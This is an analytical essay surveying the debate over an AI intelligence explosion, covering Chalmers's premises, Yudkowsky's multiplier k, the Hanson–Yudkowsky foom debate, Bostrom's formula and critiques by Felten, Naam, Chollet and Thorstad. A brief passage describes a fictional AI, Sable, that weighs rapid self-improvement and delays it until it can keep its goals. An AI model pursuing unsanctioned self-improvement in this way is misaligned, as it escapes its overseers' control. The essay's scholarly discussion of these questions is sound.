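AI systems have since done most of this, so evidence for the forecast could build up before the event. But the milestones had no dates, and nobody could say how much work would remain after the last one. Someone else in the discussion expected no useful milestones, only unrelated pieces that would suddenly combine.

### An explosion that has not happened

T. J. Rodgers, the founder of the chipmaker Cypress Semiconductor, compared the singularity with extraterrestrial life, saying "if it were there, we would have seen it by now". The LessWrong list quotes this as an example of the objection that an intelligence explosion would already have happened if it were possible. The reply beneath the quotation says only "Not true."

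Rodgers's remark suggests a serious argument. People have used tools to make better tools for a very long time, and engineers have used computers to design computers for decades. Kelly suggested that if evolution counts as a form of intelligence, intelligence has been improving itself all along. If better means of thinking lead to still better ones and the gains compound, an explosion should be well under way. Since it apparently is not, perhaps the gains do not compound.

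The computer scientist Ed Felten announced an argument of this kind in 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He used "the singularity" to mean a time when machine intelligence explodes in capability. He wrote that its proponents have to explain why it has not already happened, in a way that is consistent with their other claims.

He does not appear to have written up the argument. An update of January 8, 2018, postponed it to a later post. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* does not discuss it and ends by promising a different subject. The first post in the series, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, lists no posts after the fourth.

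### The order of events

Defenders reply that critics mistake the explosion for the cause of smarter-than-human AI, when it is a consequence. Researchers first build such an AI, by whatever means they have, and the explosion follows if that machine can improve on their work. Chalmers gave the clearest account of this order in 2010, using three levels of ability. *AI* is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. *AI++* is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

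1. Equivalence premise: people will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Extension premise: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification premise: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Conclusion: AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, though he thought a few years might be enough for the last step. These long timescales make the argument easier to defend but much less useful as a forecast.

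A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a shortage of resources could do this. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might choose not to build such machines, or the machines might choose not to build successors. He did not count everything that could prevent an explosion as a defeater, because the argument's conclusion would then be only that the explosion will happen unless something prevents it. If machines lack the ability to design better ones, for example, that is not a defeater, and the argument fails.

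Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon kept the same order in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They first argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. They then argued separately that, if human-level AI is created, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow via an intelligence explosion.

To support the amplification premise, Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a proof by induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, and let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. If every machine in the series can create a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, the series eventually passes any level of intelligence. If each generation gains 10%, for example, δ is 1.1, and intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations.

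The induction depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. He thought diminishing returns might be the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that growth assumptions of this kind lack support.

Chalmers also showed that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It needs only an ability that people can give a machine to a greater degree than they have it themselves, and that brings a proportionate ability to create more such machines. Programming skill is a candidate. Other abilities would explode only if they increased with programming skill, so there might be an explosion in scientific ability but not in wisdom. The trigger event can therefore be less demanding than Good's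 1965 definition required.

### What the order settles

In Chalmers's main argument, people build the first human-level machine and the feedback loop begins later, so a forecaster can explain that machine without explaining the explosion. Some critics reverse this order. Naam objected that a newly compiled program does not suddenly work perfectly and start "bootstrapping itself to godhood". That is a fair objection to anyone who expects self-improvement to turn an ordinary program into the first smarter-than-human AI.

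Not every defender can give this answer. In the LessWrong discussion, some participants took seriously the idea of a "seed AI", a program that starts without all the abilities of a general intelligence and acquires the rest by improving itself. If the first smarter-than-human AI arises this way, the feedback loop helps to produce it, and critics can fairly ask how the loop starts.

Most of the critics also understood that the argument puts the first human-level machine before the explosion. Allen and Greaves asked where the software for that machine would come from. The Bringsjords doubted that there would be such a machine, and Sofge complained that nobody described how it would come about. All of them were attacking the equivalence premise, which holds that such a machine will exist, so telling them that the explosion comes afterwards does not answer their objection. Chalmers recognised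 that his starting premise "needs independent support".

AI++ cannot exist unless AI does, so the conclusion can never be more probable than the equivalence premise. If there is a 50% chance of AI by some date and a 90% chance of each later step, the chance of AI++ by this route is about 40%. Someone who gives AI a 1% chance cannot give AI++ more than 1%, however convincing the later steps are. In his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers reasonably held that even a 1% chance of a singularity, by which he meant an intelligence explosion, would deserve serious thought, but this does not make the event likely.

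The order also creates a difficulty for defenders of the argument, because an explosion cannot speed up anything that comes before it. Anyone who gives a date for the first smarter-than-human AI must therefore expect people to build it at the pace of ordinary research, with whatever help weaker AI can provide.

### Arguments that people will build the first machine

Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. In the emulation argument, he claimed that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws. He argued that people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the result will be AI.

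Philosophers have attacked every step of this argument. J. R. Lucas used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that human minds are more than machines. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers answered that AI does not have to be a conventional computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers might build devices that use them too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that even a perfect emulation might not have a mind. Chalmers set this aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, since a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. He gave more weight to the possibility that something non-physical affects the brain and cannot be copied. He saw little evidence for it but did not think the matter entirely settled.

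According to the evolutionary argument, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. Critics can reply that evolution may have needed a long and complicated history that nobody could repeat, or a great deal of luck. Luck is hard to rule out because, however rarely intelligence evolves, the beings who wonder about it will always live on a planet where it did. They can therefore learn little from their own existence about how difficult the process was.

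Kelly also suggested that people may be unable to make a mind smarter than their own, just as a chimpanzee cannot, even though it is far more intelligent than an ant. Kurzweil replied that chimpanzees lack what they would need to create technology, including a thumb suited to precise work, whereas people have already modelled some of the processes in their own brains. These differences are real, but they do not prove that people can make a mind smarter than their own.

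Even if these arguments succeed, they show only that AI is possible, not which method will produce it or when. Chalmers doubted that programmers could write an AI directly, but he thought brain emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning were all plausible methods. He acknowledged that every method had proved surprisingly difficult. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

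The route to AI also affects the step from AI to AI+. Chalmers's extension premise requires that people build AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible because, as Chalmers noted, better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers argued for brain emulation in more detail than any other route, but it gives little direct support to the extension premise, though he expected emulated brains to speed up the search for another method.

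In 2010 nobody could show that machine learning would lead to human-level AI, but if it did, people could improve the algorithm and train the system for longer. The leading AI systems of 2026 came from machine learning, and their developers have kept improving them in this way. Their success is better evidence for the equivalence premise than either of Chalmers's arguments, though no system has yet matched people in every domain.

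### A threshold without a graph

In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* (2016), Horgan asked Yudkowsky how his view differed from Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky answered that he cared about only one threshold, the point at which AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement. He said that nobody had a graph of progress towards this threshold or knew where it lay, except that it should not be far above human ability, since people can do computer science. He concluded that it "can't be timed by a graph" and that nobody could know whether it was near or far.

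This was a large concession from Yudkowsky, who had once derived a four-year countdown from the doubling of computer speed, and it accepts much of what Allen and Greaves had said about schedules. But if breakthroughs are unpredictable, they may come early as well as late. This counts against Allen and Greaves's own conclusion, because no one can then be sure that the event is very far away. Yudkowsky's position is consistent, but it gives governments and companies little help in deciding how soon to prepare.

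Yudkowsky still defended a claim about the period after the threshold. If an AI can do the same work as the people improving it, each round of improvements makes possible another round k times as large. The process becomes an explosion if k stays above 1 for long enough, and fizzles out if k is below 1. He thought that the size of k depended on facts about algorithms that people could partly investigate in advance.

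Horgan called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky objected that nobody can forecast whether it will happen by psychoanalysing the people who believe in it. The same reply works against the charge that the belief is a matter of faith. Believers' motives are very weak evidence about what software can do, though some may well want a substitute for religion.

### Why earlier loops did not explode

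Defenders can reply to Rodgers and Felten that one part of the loop, the engineers' brains, never improved. Engineers used computers to design faster computers, but they still did most of the difficult thinking themselves. According to the argument, an explosion will occur only once machines can take over that thinking. If machines had not yet done so when Rodgers and Felten wrote, Good or Chalmers would not have expected an explosion.

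Felten's fourth post contains a model that supports this answer, although he intended it for another purpose. Suppose a correct decision is worth R and a wrong one W, and that AI's error rate falls steadily while the human rate stays at h. People use whichever makes fewer mistakes, so AI adds nothing until its error rate drops below h. The value of each decision then rises quickly, but never by more than h(R − W). In this model, the lack of visible benefit before the crossing point doesn't show that AI has stopped improving. But because the gain is capped, the model doesn't support an explosion, which was Felten's main point.

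The weakness of the defenders' answer is that people have become more capable as a group, even with much the same brains. Felten had written that virtually nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on Felten's first post. He wrote that human population once grew at 0.001% a year, and later at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. A population doubles in about 70,000 years at the lowest rate and in about 70 years at the highest. He added that economic output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, and that the open question is whether technology leaves room for growth of 10% or even 100% a year.

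These figures count against Rodgers, because a self-reinforcing process took place and accelerated, though over thousands of years. But they also show that unimproved brains did not prevent acceleration and cannot be the whole reason it was slow.

Critics can also use this answer to object that if one part that failed to improve was enough to hold back the whole loop, another might do the same after machines take over the thinking. One candidate is the wait for prototypes and factories, which Yudkowsky's sum left out. Chalmers also allowed that a self-improving system could in principle start the process from well below human ability, so defenders who agree with him have to explain why no program written so far has done so.

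### The explosion as an optional premise

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of artificial superintelligence. One reviewer was baffled that they gave the intelligence explosion only two sentences in the introduction and did not defend it, because the reviewer thought the rest of the book depended on it. The reviewer added that neural networks had improved steadily and predictably, which did not rule out an explosion but made it harder to excuse the book for not arguing for one.

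Yudkowsky and Soares address this point in the book's supplementary material. They think it fairly likely that an AI will learn to improve itself and become superintelligent very quickly, but their conclusion requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering events until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. Thresholds matter to them mainly because crossing one could leave people little time to react. In the story in the middle of the book, an AI called Sable considers rapid self-improvement but holds back because it does not yet know how to make a more powerful version of itself share its goals. A reader who defended the book added that forecasters now have to assume much less further progress to reach superhuman AI than they did twenty years ago.

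Yudkowsky and Soares do not need an intelligence explosion to reach their conclusion, which largely answers the reviewer's complaint. Their answer also goes further than the reply about order, because Chalmers argued that the explosion would follow from smarter-than-human AI but still needed it to reach superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares can reach superintelligence through continued ordinary progress, so their forecast rests on something researchers can measure from year to year. But this does not support the claim that an explosion will happen, and anyone who predicts one still has to show that the gains from self-improvement would compound.

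## Whether self-improvement would compound: the dispute of 2008 to 2024

Even if people build a smarter-than-human AI, an intelligence explosion follows only if the gains from self-improvement do not dwindle. Good assumed they would not. From 2008 onwards, writers on both sides used equations, the history of technology and the evolution of the human brain to try to work out whether he was right.

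### The multiplier k

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used k, a quantity from nuclear physics, to frame the question of whether self-improvement would compound. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. In physics, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in this way. In self-improvement, k is the ratio of each gain to the one before it.

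Suppose an AI's first improvement to itself is worth 10 units of ability. If k stays the same, the total gain after n rounds is:

10 × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

With k = 0.5, the gains halve each time and the total never passes 20. With k = 1, every round adds 10 units, for a total of 100 after ten rounds. With k = 1.5, the gains are 10, 15, 22.5 and so on, and the total passes 1,100 after ten rounds. Chalmers's series of machines, each 10% more intelligent than its designer, has a k of 1.1.

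How fast the total rises also depends on the generation time, the time one turn of the loop takes. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Its k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The reaction was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If none had emerged late and k had been the same, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

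Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI. If k is well below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. This would happen if, for example, w units of thought returned only log(w). A thousand units would then return about 6.908, and reinvesting that return would raise the figure to about 6.915 and hardly any further. If k is slightly above 1, AI ability grows steadily, as the world economy does. If k is far above 1 and the generation time is short, an intelligence explosion follows.

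Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion. In his scenario, an AI rewrites its own software or gets access to far more computers, and becomes intelligent enough to predict the structure of proteins, which helps it build molecular machines and much faster processors. Part of this scenario is now out of date, because Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 without an intelligence explosion. AlphaFold was a specialised program that could do little else, so predicting protein structures was a much weaker sign of general intelligence than Yudkowsky had assumed.

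### One machine or a whole economy

Yudkowsky had argued about these questions with Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts and a transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" was their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's ability.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared self-improvement to reinvesting the income from a bond. If the investor spends the income, the total received grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the investor uses it to buy more bonds, the growth is exponential:

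dy/dt = my, so y = e^(mt)

Engineers with unchanging brains had produced exponential progress in computing, so he thought it would be very odd if progress stayed merely exponential once the improving computers did the research themselves. He expected self-improvement either to peter out or to go "foom". In his view, a steady rise slow enough for people to follow would require diminishing returns at exactly the right rate, a narrow condition he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

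One reader pointed out that m in the bond equation can take any value. If it is 2% a year, ability doubles about every 35 years, and the equation does not make this less likely than doubling every hour. Yudkowsky told another sceptical reader that human timescales are a narrow part of the range of possible speeds, so an AI would probably be either much slower or much faster. The reader answered that AI starts out on a human timescale because people do all the early work. The bond equation shows that reinvestment speeds up growth, but it does not show that fizzle and foom are the only possible outcomes.

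Hanson expected growth to speed up enormously too. By his account, growth had jumped to a much faster rate about four times: with animal brains some 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. In 2008 he estimated that another jump would cut the economy's doubling time from about fifteen years to between a week and a month. He imagined the growth might come from computer emulations of human brains, which people could copy as soon as they had the hardware.

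Hanson rejected the idea that one project could race ahead of everyone else. He thought innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, which spread because inventors sell them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the debate, illustrates his view with mechanical gears, which led to steam engines, which led to railways. To get ahead, a small team would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, and Hanson saw no reason to think it could.

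Yudkowsky answered that this depends on whether improvements spread. China's economy was growing faster than Australia's because China could import knowledge produced elsewhere. Early humans left chimpanzees further and further behind because human genes did not spread to chimpanzees. If AI projects kept their methods secret, or if their systems were too different to share code, the leader could pull away in the same way. But if the systems were similar and their owners traded improvements, all of them would advance together. Yudkowsky leaned towards expecting a single leader, although the rapid progress of chess programs after programmers began to share their code had made him less sure.

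So far, events have fitted Hanson's view better on this point. Several companies have AI systems of similar ability and broadly similar design. This is evidence about who would take part in an explosion, but it doesn't show whether one would happen. If each generation of AI across the industry helped to build a better one, and progress became very rapid as a result, that would still be an intelligence explosion.

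Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson trusted measured long-run trends and distrusted new theories about things nobody had seen. Yudkowsky replied that a trend produced by human engineers need not continue once the engineers are no longer human. He imagined minds running a million times faster than human ones, which would live through the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in about 21 hours. He thought it would be strange if such minds still needed eighteen months to design the next generation of chips. He also complained that everyone who relied on trends picked a different one. Kurzweil chose computing, Hanson chose economic growth, and a participant in an online discussion chose failed prophecies of a new world.

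Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted the course of AI well. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records that Hanson thought AI was probably at least a century away and that the boom at the time looked much like earlier ones. That forecast is very hard to defend now that AI systems write software and prove famous conjectures. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that attempts to predict AI from growth in computing power seemed "entirely pointless", since he expected better algorithms to matter far more. Companies have since made much of their progress by training larger networks with more computing power, and Yudkowsky has acknowledged that this method advanced much faster than he had expected in 2008.

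### Evidence from evolution, chess and the brain

Nobody had a self-improving AI to study in 2013, so Yudkowsky relied mainly on evidence from human evolution. If each increase in intelligence were much harder than the last, evolution should have slowed. But the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took roughly 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took about 1.8 million.

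He thought brain size supported the same conclusion. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, more efficient brains should have shrunk and done the same work with less energy. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that better circuits made extra brain tissue more valuable.

Critics can answer that equal periods of time need not represent equal amounts of selection, because selection for intelligence may have become much stronger once early humans competed mainly by outwitting one another. Yudkowsky accepted this, but he argued from population genetics that the returns could not have fallen very far. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and a weaker one has less. If mutations that improved the brain had come to add almost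 no fitness, hardly any would have spread.

Language is a more serious difficulty. Much of the difference between what people and chimpanzees have achieved, such as landing on the Moon, comes from people's ability to pool what they know. A species can acquire language only once, so an AI might not find another gain of that size. Yudkowsky doubted that a species as young as ours had already passed every such threshold, and he pointed out that people cannot copy skills directly into one another's brains, as AIs might. Still, the evolutionary record covers only abilities up to the human level, and the improvements came from natural selection rather than from minds improving themselves. The record is some evidence against a steep rise in difficulty below the human level but very little evidence about what happens above it.

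Better software has allowed chess programs to play much better with less computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, carried out 11.8 billion operations a second and had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on a desktop computer that carried out 2.4 billion, about a fifth as many. This supports the idea that an AI could improve a great deal without new chips, although people, rather than an AI, wrote both chess programs.

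Yudkowsky also argued that the brain's hardware leaves plenty of room for improvement. Neurons fire between about 2 and 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. These figures show that much faster thinking is physically possible. But finding much better ways of thinking mattered more to his argument, and the figures don't show that anyone can do that.

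He also presented evidence on the other side. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded that no single law of returns covered all these cases, and he proposed that researchers look for a causal model that would fit them all. He made the question much clearer but did not answer it, because he had no such model himself.

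### Bostrom's formula and the crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simple formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Progress is fast when optimization power is high and recalcitrance is low.

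Some of the effort to improve an AI system comes from people and some from the system itself. Bostrom defined the "crossover" as the point beyond which the system's own actions, rather than the work of others, mainly drive its improvement. This defined trigger event is less demanding than Good's trigger, since a machine could reach it while remaining poor at tasks unrelated to AI research. People could also see the crossover approaching if they could measure how much of the progress was due to the AI. But the definition does not explain how anyone would build a system that can do so much of the work.

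Nor does passing the crossover guarantee an explosion. Let I be the system's intelligence, in units chosen so that the system contributes I units of effort and everyone else together contributes 1. The crossover then comes at I = 1. In his main example, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/I. This gives:

dI/dt = g × I × (1 + I)

The constant g is set so that outside effort alone would double I every 18 months. The table compares this case with two others that have the same speed at the crossover but differ in recalcitrance.

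| Recalcitrance as I rises | Time from the crossover until I doubles | Time until I is a thousand times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | about 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | about 15 months | about 2,150 years |

In the top row, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, so the equation must break down before then. The three cases differ only by a factor of two in the time until the first doubling, but by a factor of more than a thousand in the time until the thousandfold rise. People could therefore pass the crossover, watch AI ability double and still not know whether an explosion had begun.

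The equations have no jump at the crossover, the point where the system does half of the work. The system's share rises smoothly from 40% to 50% to 60%, and the feedback speeds up progress both before and after the halfway point. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* accordingly uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, starting from when people still do almost all of the work.

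Bostrom based the assumption in the top row on the history of computing. If roughly constant effort doubles a system's ability every 18 months, the same effort brings ever larger absolute gains, so recalcitrance must be falling. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant. The research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same pace rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so he concludes that recalcitrance rose.

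On Bostrom's definition, it did not. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of millions over those years, so the effort needed to add one more fell enormously, though by somewhat less than Bostrom's assumption implies. Thorstad's objection that transistors are not intelligence is stronger. If intelligence rises much more slowly than the number of transistors, the history of chips does not show that intelligence gets easier to improve.

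### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

Felten made this objection in 2018 on the Princeton CITP blog, with chess as the example. The Elo rating is the usual measure of chess skill, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. From the 1980s onwards, computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms grew exponentially, but the ratings of the best programs rose almost linearly.

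Felten suggested that designing machines might be like playing chess, so that exponential increases in a machine's intelligence would bring only steady increases in its skill as a designer. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, rising roughly as T log(T), where T is time, and there would be no explosion. Between T = 100 and T = 1,000, for instance, it would grow about fifteenfold, compared with tenfold for linear growth. Felten admitted that nobody could be sure machine design works like this, but he found it very plausible and thought the burden of proof lay with those who predict an explosion.

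His argument depends on the scale. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to odds of about 1.8 to 1, and a lead of 1,000 points to more than 300 to 1. So if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither scale is obviously right for measuring intelligence.

What matters for an explosion is how much a given rise in skill speeds up the next one. Suppose that design skill S behaves just like a chess rating and rises by the same amount with every doubling of effective computing power C, which counts better algorithms as well as faster chips. Suppose also that designers raise C by a percentage each year that is proportional to their skill. Then, with a and b constant:

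S = a ln(C)

d(ln C)/dt = bS

dS/dt = abS

Skill now grows exponentially, even though each doubling of computing power adds only a fixed amount to it. Felten's conclusion follows if designers add fixed amounts to a machine's intelligence, but not if they multiply what they start with. Human engineers have mostly multiplied, although they needed more and more people to do it. The chess record does not show which kind of growth AI designers would produce, so it justifies dropping Good's word "unquestionably" but not ruling out an explosion.

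### When each step costs more

Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), argued that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Chemists cannot feasibly solve the equation needed to model a molecule exactly if it has more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods need four times as much computation when the molecule doubles in size.

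He applied the same rule to intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.4. That successor would manage a gain of only 19%, and the next one 9%. The total improvement could never exceed a doubling:

2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2

The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on the odd assumption that each gain depends on how far the designer surpasses its own designer. A team whose ability stayed the same would therefore make no progress, whereas chip engineers with ordinary human brains have made progress for decades. Naam's general point still holds, because k will be below 1 if each improvement is sufficiently harder than the last, but he had no evidence that designing intelligence follows his rule. His chemical example has also weakened, because a problem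 that is intractable in its exact form may still have a good shortcut. AlphaFold predicted how proteins fold by learning from known structures, without solving the exact equations.

Naam's other argument was about companies. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones, yet the time between doublings stayed roughly constant. *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) discusses Hanson's similar argument that firms are already superintelligences and improve only slowly. Defenders can reply, as they did to Rodgers, that the people inside these firms did not get more intelligent.

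Yudkowsky also doubted that a large group amounts to a great mind. Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against a team of members of the public from around the world. Scientists spend years at school learning what others already know, pass on their ideas slowly through speech and writing, and sleep for a third of their lives. An AI that could copy itself and share its knowledge directly would avoid much of this waste. That possibility weakens Naam's claim that the first smarter-than-human AI would be no match for the many thousands of people whose work had gone into it. However, an AI that needed most of the world's computers to run could not make many copies of itself.

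Naam's forecast about research has proved largely wrong. He wrote that very little work on strong AI was under way and that companies had no incentive to do it. Several of the world's largest companies now compete to build AI that can do most intellectual work. But he was thinking mainly of sentient machines, and he correctly expected strong demand for AI assistants that carry out complex instructions, whether or not they are conscious.

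### Intelligence and its surroundings

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet attacked the idea that a mind can become more intelligent by improving itself in isolation. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in the body of an octopus, he suggested, might not survive for long. Most of what people can do comes from books, tools and institutions that others have built over centuries, so a better brain would soon be limited by its surroundings. He added that scientists already improve their own tools, yet science advances at a fairly steady pace even though the effort put into it grows exponentially.

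Yudkowsky had considered a similar argument in 2013. He thought chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could pass skills directly from brain to brain. People also write software with brains that evolved for life on the savanna. So human achievements require a rich culture, but the quality of the brain also matters.

Chollet's argument is weaker against the AI systems that companies later built than against an isolated mind. Developers train these systems on an enormous body of human writing, and the systems can use computers, search for information and run programs, so they start with much of the culture that he said a new mind would lack. But in many fields, an AI would still need experiments to discover what people don't already know. His objection is therefore a better argument that an explosion might be slow than that it is impossible.

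### Whether rapid growth would last

In 2024, Thorstad made the most systematic case against the intelligence explosion. He granted that AI might approach human intelligence, but gave five reasons to doubt the assumption that its intelligence would then keep growing at a very high rate until it was perhaps hundreds or thousands of times greater.

He begins with the burden of proof. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, so a sudden explosion requires faster growth. Few things grow that fast for long. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published a model in which world population became infinite in 2026. It is now late 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion.

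This is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but it is hard to judge how unlikely an explosion was to begin with. The estimate depends on whether one compares it with Hanson's history of growth, which contains several sudden accelerations, or with a list of failed prophecies, which contains none. Growth also does not have to last forever to matter. Suppose the first improvement is again worth 10 units, and k starts at 1.5 but falls by 0.1 after every round. The gains stop growing after six rounds and then shrink towards zero, but the total still reaches about 274 units. Whether this counts as an explosion depends on how much ability a unit represents.

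Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the problems themselves become harder.

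Falling productivity slows the loop but does not necessarily stop it. For chips, the eighteenfold increase in research effort is about four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of the transistor count. If the chips had done the research, and if twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research effort, progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find. Researchers have since tried to estimate the same ratio for AI software.

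Thorstad's third concern is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth stays as slow as before, the whole is only ten times as fast. Mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build. Yudkowsky had already argued that an AI would choose improvements that avoid long waits. An investment that grows by a tenth of a percent every hour, if reinvested, multiplies more than six-thousandfold in a year, so it beats one that returns a hundredfold at the end of the year. An AI might therefore work on its software first. This answer is convincing only while software improvements remain available and do not require long experiments. Even a tenfold increase in speed, however, would fit a decade of research into a year.

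Physical limits will eventually stop any growth. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing them more tightly makes them harder to cool. Defenders of the argument accept that such limits exist but dispute where they lie. Yudkowsky's comparison of neurons with electronics suggests that the limits on speed, at least, are far above the human brain. A limit far above human ability would still leave room for an explosion before growth stopped.

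Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. This is his most important reason, because several of the replies above fail if it is right. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In all five fields, exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance.

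Thorstad uses the same reasoning against Chalmers, who had argued that small differences in ability can produce large differences in results, citing Turing, who helped to invent the computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers, so the example does not show that design ability rises in step with intelligence.

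These objections succeed against the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom, neither of whom showed that growth would continue at a high rate. But Thorstad goes further and says it should be uncontroversial that the explosion hypothesis is false. His evidence does not support that much confidence, because it depends on the scales he chose. A linear rise in Elo ratings, for example, can be an exponential rise on another scale.

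Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that rises exponentially, and wrote that nobody had yet done so. He mentioned Chollet's proposal to define intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and to test it with a set of visual puzzles called ARC. *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on a harder version, and in November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But these scores cannot rise above 100%, so they cannot show whether the underlying ability is growing exponentially.

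In 2025 the research group METR proposed a better candidate, an AI's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks the AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR found that the time horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months for six years, which is the kind of exponential rise Thorstad had asked for. But spending on computing and research also grew exponentially over those years, and people did most of the research, so the trend does not show that the gains would compound if AI took over the work.

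## Automated AI research as the starting point, 2021 to 2026

Good's trigger event was a machine far better than every person at every intellectual activity. Since about 2021, many writers on the intelligence explosion have used a less demanding trigger, AI that can do AI research. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 about AI that could do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Others narrowed this to the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, argued that "once models can automate AI research itself, that's enough", because the automated researchers could then remove the remaining obstacles to automating everything else. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) opened a talk with this passage and turned its claim into the title, *Is Automating AI Research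 Enough for a Growth Explosion?*

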